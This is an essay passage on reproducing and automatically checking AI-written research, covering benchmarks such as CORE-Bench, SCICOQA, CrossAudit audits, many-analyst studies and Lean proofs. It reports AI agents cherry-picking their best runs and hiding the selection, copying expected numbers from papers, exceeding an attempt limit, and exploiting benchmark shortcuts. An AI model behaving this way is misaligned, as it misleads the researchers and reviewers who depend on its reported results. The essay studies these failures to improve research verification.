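Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Beel and colleagues therefore want the published record to include the prompts and the exact model. How much this matters depends on what the checker tries to repeat.

Having an AI system repeat a whole study will almost certainly produce a different paper. When ScientistOne worked on one problem three times, an automated reviewer gave the three papers 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Rerunning the finished code is more likely to give the same result, because many of these programs never call a language model. ScientistOne's programs reproduced their scores in all 12 reruns.

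The same difficulty arises when a study uses a language model to measure something. The paper on personality traits used language models to judge some of its results, so a rerun could give different scores even if nobody had made a mistake. The company that provides a model may also update or withdraw it before the rerun. These effects are plausible, but the audits above did not measure how often they change a published number.

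The computing required already limits what codecheckers can rerun, and it can be a greater obstacle with AI-produced research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and one late experiment took nine hours on three of them. Most volunteers would be unable to repeat that work.

Meng and colleagues chose their problems partly because the scoring programs gave stable results, so their 70% success rate comes from work that is unusually easy to check.

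Writing the papers is cheap by comparison. Beel and colleagues paid about $6 a paper for the language model, and Zhang and colleagues paid about $9. Kong and colleagues report that FARS, a system from the company Analemma, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At CODECHECK's usual two to five hours per check, people would need 200 to 500 hours to check those papers, not counting the time spent waiting for the computers.

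### One model as programmer, tester and author

Agreement between two programs, or between a program and its tests, is weaker evidence when the same model wrote both. Meng and colleagues add that an early error can make a paper look more coherent, because every later section repeats it. Ding and colleagues warn that a system's criticism of its own work is not an independent check.

Beel's test supports this. The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, mainly because they used a single small dataset. It overlooked the flawed results and the missing sections.

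Kirgis and colleagues' results were more mixed. Their agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that human experts made later. The self-reviews were milder than the experts' reviews, usually giving a "weak reject". The larger problem was that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. A model can apparently spot weaknesses in its own work, at least the kind that reviewers often write about. But because the agents rejected every draft, it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good paper.

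Splitting the work between separate stages doesn't automatically help. AutoResearchClaw had the worst match between papers and code, at 3 of 15, because its writing stage had no access to the program's logic and made up names and descriptions for the algorithm. The writer needs to see the code, but the person or model that checks the result should work independently.

### The best of many runs

An agent can try dozens of variations in a day and report only the best one. That result will reproduce as well as any other, like Benureau and Rougier's steadily climbing random walk.

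Suppose a new method and an old one both score 80% on average, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If an agent runs the new method with 20 different seeds and reports only the best run, the reported score will be nearly 82% on average. A codechecker who uses the same seed will get the same score. Running the method with 20 new seeds would give an average of about 80%, which would show that the reported score was inflated, but CODECHECK does not require that test.

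In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. When the researcher removed the selection that went beyond what the rules allowed, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Suwannik's instructions also made it easier to select a lucky result, since the agent could try up to 20 times and had to stop at the first success. If each attempt had a 5% chance of beating the published result by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). In one experiment the agent exceeded the limit and made 38 attempts, which would raise the chance to 86%. Luck can't explain his most dramatic results, such as a program that ran 193 times faster, but it is a more serious concern for small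 gains in accuracy.

Not every agent selects its results this way. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents reported negative findings, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down its hypotheses in advance. Before the experiment, seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would cherry-pick or manipulate its statistics.

People also run an analysis many ways and publish the most impressive version, and they seldom keep a record of the rest. Suwannik's agent had to save each attempt as a numbered script, with its results and a note on what had changed, so a reader with those files could count how many attempts failed before one succeeded. A codechecker who received only the final script would not know about the 37 others.

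## Automated checks that go further than a rerun

AI systems can write papers far faster than volunteers can check them, so several research groups have tried to automate the checking. Some of their programs do a codechecker's job faster. Others compare the code with the paper, search the data for faults or check a mathematical proof, and can address questions that a rerun leaves open. The table lists five kinds of check and which of the five questions each one bears on.

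| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reruns a paper | Code, data and instructions | Numbers from the new run | 1. Reported output |
| Comparison of paper and code | The paper and its code | A list of places where they disagree | 2. Code and paper |
| Audit of code, results or data | The files and a description of what they should contain | Objections, graded by seriousness | 1, 2 or 3, depending on the files |
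| Independent reanalysis | The data and the research question | Many separate estimates | 4. Method |
| Proof checking | A formal statement and its proof | Accepted or rejected | 5, for the formal statement only |

### Agents that rerun papers

*CORE-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, that measures how well AI agents rerun research code. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets a paper's code, data and README, and must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and each uses code from Code Ocean that was known to reproduce.

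CORE-Bench's creators built an agent that got 60% of the easiest tasks right. The best agent of 2024 got 19% of the hardest right, according to Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code had reached 77.78% (35 of 45 tasks) on Princeton's *Claude Code* leaderboard page. Some of its ten failures were grading mistakes, and correcting them by hand brought the score close to the maximum. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

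Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then read the agents' logs to see how they had got their answers. Fifteen tasks contained errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a problem nobody could solve. Twenty tasks offered a shortcut: an agent might find the answer in a file that came with the code, and could score without running anything. Weaker agents had not got far enough to expose these problems.

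The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. The best agent got all 39 right and the next four missed one each. With so few tasks, a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of about 91%. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in the agent that the benchmark's creators built.

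An agent succeeds at a task on this benchmark if its answers match the recorded ones. Because all the papers reproduce, a high score shows that an agent can get working code to run, but not how often it would wrongly approve a paper whose results do not reproduce.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested a little of that with a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. When one wrong answer counted as a failure for the whole paper, the scores were 78.0% and 35.8%. Claude Code's 78.0% is about what one would expect, since a paper has four tasks on average and 0.934⁴ is 76%.

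Claude Code probably didn't get these results by remembering the papers. The team removed identifying details from the files, and Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11% of the papers. It also did as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks in every run. When the team also gave them the published papers, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, or about 11 errors in 30 attempts, and Codex's fell to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A human codechecker who did this would be writing false certificates. An agent can instead run the code without the paper, and a separate program can compare the numbers afterwards. Little is lost by withholding the paper, because having it raised Claude Code's overall score by only about one percentage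 point.

Claude Code also repaired every package that would not run, adding missing software and correcting file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Under CODECHECK, a codechecker would have reported these faults and waited for the author to fix them. Automatic repair saves days of correspondence, but the published number then comes from code that the agent has edited. A certificate would need to list the edits so that readers could tell a corrected file path from a changed formula.

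For now, the most practical use of agents may be to help human checkers. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on 20 machine-learning and social science papers. People who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce a paper. The true time saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

### Comparing the paper with the code

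An agent can rerun code perfectly and still miss that the paper's method section describes something other than what the code does, as happened with several of the AI-written papers from DeepScientist. Finding such errors requires comparing the paper with the code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well language models do this.

They define a paper–code discrepancy more narrowly than the plain meaning of the words. The mismatch has to alter the scientific logic, the experiment or the mathematics, and it falls into one of three types:

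- a difference, where the code does something other than what the paper describes;
- a paper omission, where the code includes an important step that the paper leaves out;
- a code omission, where the paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In one example, a paper describes adjusting a signal by multiplying it by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which limits the possible adjustments. The paper doesn't mention this step.

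Baumgärtner and Gurevych leave out ordinary bugs because they consider these unrelated to the paper's description. The invented recovery script, which drops its last patient, is a borderline case because it contradicts the sentence "we averaged all five recovery times" but is also plainly a bug. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formula is borderline for the same reason. A good score on this test therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker would catch either error.

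For the real examples, the researchers collected 10,636 problem reports that users had posted about code repositories linked to papers, had a language model pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after reading them. They also used GPT-5 to extract 132 candidates from 171 published attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers, and kept 65. Two language models then checked each of these 124 against the paper and the code, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. That left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers.

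Nearly all of the real cases come from computer science. To cover other fields, the researchers had GPT-5 make small changes to the code of 204 papers, half of them from fields such as physics, statistics and electrical engineering. This added 543 synthetic discrepancies.

They then gave 22 models the papers and code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real ones, or 43 of 92. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had also written them. The models did worse on long repositories and on recent papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training. Paper omissions were the hardest to detect, because a missing step leaves nothing in the text to compare the code with, and all research code contains details too minor to include in a paper.

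The true detection rate may be lower still. The test set includes only discrepancies that users had already noticed, and it leaves out any that both checking models rejected. One of those two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tied for the top score. Newer models are now available, though, and may do better.

False alarms were a smaller problem. For 20 papers, the researchers checked the predictions that matched nothing on their list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct about 94% of the time and GPT-5 about 86%, so the models had found many real discrepancies missing from the list. Adding them brought the list to 129, of which GPT-5 had found about half.

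A tool like this is more useful when it finds something than when it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of papers have one serious discrepancy, and that a tool catches 46.7% of them and never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance of a discrepancy only from 30% to about 19%. Baumgärtner and Gurevych make a similar point, that a person can dismiss a false alarm but nobody follows up a discrepancy the tool missed.

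### A model from another company as auditor

Comparing a paper with its code checks only one part of a study. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how well a language model audits scientific code, reported results and datasets, using a system called CrossAudit. Ordinary programs first check whatever a program can settle, such as whether a file exists or a number matches its source. A language model then reads the same files and lists its objections, and the system flags the work if the model calls any of them serious. The auditing model must come from a different company than the model that wrote the work, so that it doesn't judge output from its own model family.

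He began with short general-purpose programs, 110 of which had passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. The auditor flagged 10.7% of these 110 in a single reading and 30.0% in eight readings combined. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the programs that passed every test. Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover, raised the 30.0% to 60.9% and the 16.0% to 36.7%. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an auditor that flagged every program would also detect every faulty one.

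Many of the misses may not be the auditor's fault. Models from three families read the programs, and none raised a serious objection to 57 of the faulty ones. Two language models judged that for 44 of these 57, the written description didn't determine the answer the hidden test expected.

**Scientific code.** Dong took research problems that scientists had broken into small steps, each with numerical tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program for each step, and the study used 81 faulty programs and 150 correct ones. The auditor saw a description of the step but none of the tests. Over eight readings, it flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. It objected to some correct programs because they didn't solve the whole problem, though each was meant to solve only one step. When Dong reworded the task to name the step, false alarms fell to 36.0% and detection to 72.8%.

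Even the improved version produces a lot of wasted work. If 20 programs in 100 are faulty, it flags about 15 of them and about 29 of the 80 good ones, so only one flagged program in three fails its tests. It is uncertain how many of the other flags are wrong, because the benchmark itself has contradictory instructions and over-strict tests.

**Reported results.** For each of 74 correct programs, Dong built a small package containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. The report had to cite the file and line each number came from. He then made a damaged copy of each package. In 49 copies he made the files inconsistent, for example by flipping a sign or swapping two digits. In the other 25 he put the same false number in the log, the results file and the report.

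The program that traces each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 consistent fabrications, as expected of a check that only compares files with each other. The language model flagged 23 of the fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave 1000 for a quantity that the model calculated as 1. Two of the model's 23 correct flags relied on incorrect arithmetic.

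Rerunning the code caught 70 of the 74 damaged packages, because a fabricated log can't change what the program prints. The other four had outputs so close to zero that the change fell within the default tolerance of the comparison function, which ignores differences below about a hundred-millionth. If a program prints 0.000000000002 and the report gives a number a thousand times larger, the function still treats them as matching. The National Academies' advice to understand the variation before setting a tolerance applies to software defaults as well.

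The tracing check is also stricter than the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which accepted a value found anywhere in an agent's files. Requiring the agent to cite the exact line rules out many misattributed numbers, but an agent would still pass if it took a number from the wrong experiment and cited its line correctly.

**Data.** For the third study, Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows from four tables of measurements in the physical sciences, each with a description of its columns. Half the samples were clean, and half contained a planted fault such as mixed units, duplicated rows or two swapped columns. A fixed set of rules written from the descriptions flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and no clean ones. The language model flagged 65 faulty samples and four clean ones. Together, the two methods flagged 112 of the faulty samples, or 80%.

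The two methods missed different errors. The rules caught every duplicated row, while the model caught none. The model flagged an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. Someone had converted that one value to ångströms. Neither method caught any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled part of the column to be predicted. Shuffling leaves each value plausible and disrupts only the relationship between the columns.

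Dong's auditor also found mistakes that he had made himself. It raised serious objections to 12 of the 74 undamaged results packages, and when he read the objections, he found that eight were right. In several of the packages, the report stated incorrectly that the program had read its inputs from a file, when they were written into the code. Counting all 12 objections as false alarms would have overstated the auditor's false alarm rate.

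These numbers are encouraging, but the faults were planted in files small enough for a model to read in one go. Real datasets have thousands of rows or more, and even in the small files the model missed every fault that required comparing many rows. Dong is an independent researcher, and his study is a preprint. Language models did all the rating, no person checked a sample, and one of the models he measured also reviewed his reports.

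### Figures that regenerate from readings that cannot be repeated

Dong's own materials show how much an exact rerun can leave out, even one that should satisfy a codechecker. He describes a single command that regenerates the paper's four main figures and a table of results, then checks that each is byte-for-byte identical to the published file. The command needs no network connection and calls no language model.

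The command starts from stored records, such as counts and ratings, that came from thousands of readings by language models. Dong keeps the raw readings in a separate archive, which someone could use to rebuild the records exactly. Without it, they would have to pay for new readings and would get slightly different numbers. In one of the smaller studies, one rater's prompts and replies were kept in a temporary folder and lost. Nobody can now check how that rater produced its ratings, which still feed into reported figures.

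A byte-for-byte match doesn't protect against a mistake in the analysis code either. In one study, a review found that a program was loading the wrong set of repeated readings for one model, and Dong had to recompute every comparison between models.

### One dataset, many analysts

None of these checks shows whether another reasonable method would have given a different answer. The most direct way to find out is to give the same data and question to many analysts who don't see each other's work.

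In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin, but the estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

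Much of the variety came from choices about what to adjust for, such as the player's position or the league. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of these factors. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses explained the spread in results.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses about which regions would be active. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and they reached conflicting conclusions on several hypotheses. The disagreement often arose late in the analysis, between teams whose maps of brain activity had looked very similar partway through. However, combining the maps from all the teams showed significant agreement about the active regions.

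As with the lockdown models, a codechecker could have certified all of these analyses. A reader who sees only one published analysis cannot tell whether it is near the middle of the spread or at its edge.

The spread of results includes poor analysis choices as well as good ones, so it can exaggerate how uncertain the answer is. It can also understate that uncertainty, because all the analyses start from the same data. If the football records had left out some matches, all 29 teams would have been missing them.

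Such studies take a lot of organising, so few research questions are studied this way. AI analysts make them much easier to run, since one researcher can start dozens of runs on the same dataset and compare the answers. But the spread of those answers can easily be misleading. Alizadeh and colleagues found that slightly rewording the instructions to prioritise agreement with the published results could push coding agents towards analyses that confirmed them. A hundred agents given that instruction might agree closely and still be wrong.

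Repeated runs of one model may also be less independent than they look. Dong had a second auditor, set to pick its most likely answer, read each of his 110 faulty general-purpose programs eight times. Its verdict varied on only three. Eight people with different training would probably have disagreed more often. A panel of AI analysts therefore needs several models, neutral instructions, and a record of every run, including those with unwelcome answers.

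### Proof checking

Mathematics has a much stronger automatic check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Ding and colleagues call proof assistants the purest case of a system whose output a machine can check without relying on another model to judge it. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and however many attempts failed first.

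Rechecking a proof in Lean is far more informative than a typical rerun. If Lean accepts the proof again, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a fault in Lean itself. Almost no wrong statements pass this check, so by Bayes' rule one success is enough to justify near certainty.

Proof checking became more prominent in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. A reader who wants to rely on one of these results should therefore first check whether it has a formal proof.

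Even with a Lean proof, a reader has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the manuscript. Suppose a paper claims that every even number greater than 2 has some property, but the formal version says "every even prime greater than 2". There are no such primes, because 2 is the only even one. The formal statement is therefore true whatever the property is, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines, even though the paper's claim remains unproved.

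Lean's conventions can cause less obvious mismatches. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the result must also be a natural number. A formula that relies on ordinary subtraction can therefore change meaning in the formal version without an error message. An author can also add an axiom or use a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list the axioms and placeholders that a theorem depends on, so a reader can easily check for them.

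A mathematician still has to compare the statement with the paper, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument. For a theorem about familiar objects, it may mean reading a few lines. If the manuscript introduces new definitions, the reader has to check all of those as well. The manuscript's text may also draw conclusions that go beyond the theorem in the Lean file.

The method carries over only partly to empirical research. A proof could show that the repaired recovery script averages every value in its input, but not that patients at one clinic represent the region, because that is an empirical question about the patients.

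### Verifying logs when the code stays private

Most of these checks need the code or the data, and authors often release neither. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model, which they had tuned on 100 papers, to count how many papers from five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025 came with public code for training or testing the model. Depending on the conference, about 40% to 50% did. They report a marked decline in 2025, but their counts seem more mixed. The share fell by seven percentage points from the previous edition at one conference and by one or two points at three others, and it rose slightly at the fifth.

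They argue that if conferences can't force authors to make their work reproducible, they should at least make the reported results easier to verify. Here "verify" means checking records of an experiment, which differs from how engineers use the word. They propose that authors submit two kinds of material with each paper.

1. **Experiment logs.** These record the size of the dataset, the training settings and how the model's errors changed during training. Reviewers would compare them with the paper. They might notice that a model had trained on more data than the authors claimed, or that the authors had picked the best moment from several training runs.
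2. **Result files and the scoring program.** A reviewer would run the scoring program on the model's saved predictions and compare the scores with those in the paper. If a paper claims 85.3% accuracy on 1,000 pictures, the file should contain 853 correct answers.

The conference would then publish a rating for each paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "unavailable". Authors could ask for an exemption if their paper is theoretical or uses private data.

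The scoring check reruns only the last stage of the study. It would catch a number copied wrongly into a table, or a score calculated with the wrong formula. It starts from predictions that only the authors could have produced, so it can't show how those predictions were made. A model trained on the test answers would pass. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that the rating would not certify that the training was correct or the outputs authentic.

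One objection is that reviewers are already short of time. The researchers timed five experienced reviewers, who needed about five minutes for a short scoring script and between 45 minutes and an hour for a long one. They suggest appointing one person per paper to check the script, which they estimate would have meant about one paper per reviewer at a recent NeurIPS. But five people is a very small sample, and the researchers prepared the scripts themselves. Scripts from rushed authors would probably take longer.

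Reviewers may also ignore the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues oversaw the review of 74 submissions to recent computer-vision conferences, 16 of which included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and only to praise the authors for sharing it. The proposal tries to prevent this by making reviewers rate the code, but they could easily do so without opening the files.

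Forgery is the harder problem. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that a dishonest author could easily have an AI system invent matching logs and predictions. They reply that preparing the material would help careless authors find their own mistakes, and that a forged log would be much harder to excuse as an oversight. Both replies seem right, but they support the proposal mainly as a defence against error. Such a check is weak against deliberate fraud. Dong's tracing program, for example, passed all 25 consistent fabrications.

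Some conferences and journals, such as the database conference VLDB, already require authors to submit code, and some researchers refuse to compare their work with any paper that comes without it. Chris Drummond, by contrast, has argued that reproducibility isn't essential to science, and that if code were required, papers would be accepted on narrow technical criteria alone.

Hicsonmez and colleagues would prefer a secure server run by a third party. Authors would upload their private code, models and data, the server would rerun the experiment, and a language model would search the code for tricks such as answers written into the program. Because the server would produce the outputs itself, forged logs would be useless. They think such a server is unlikely in the near future because it would be expensive to build, secure and maintain, and they suggest trying the log checks first at a single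 event such as a workshop.
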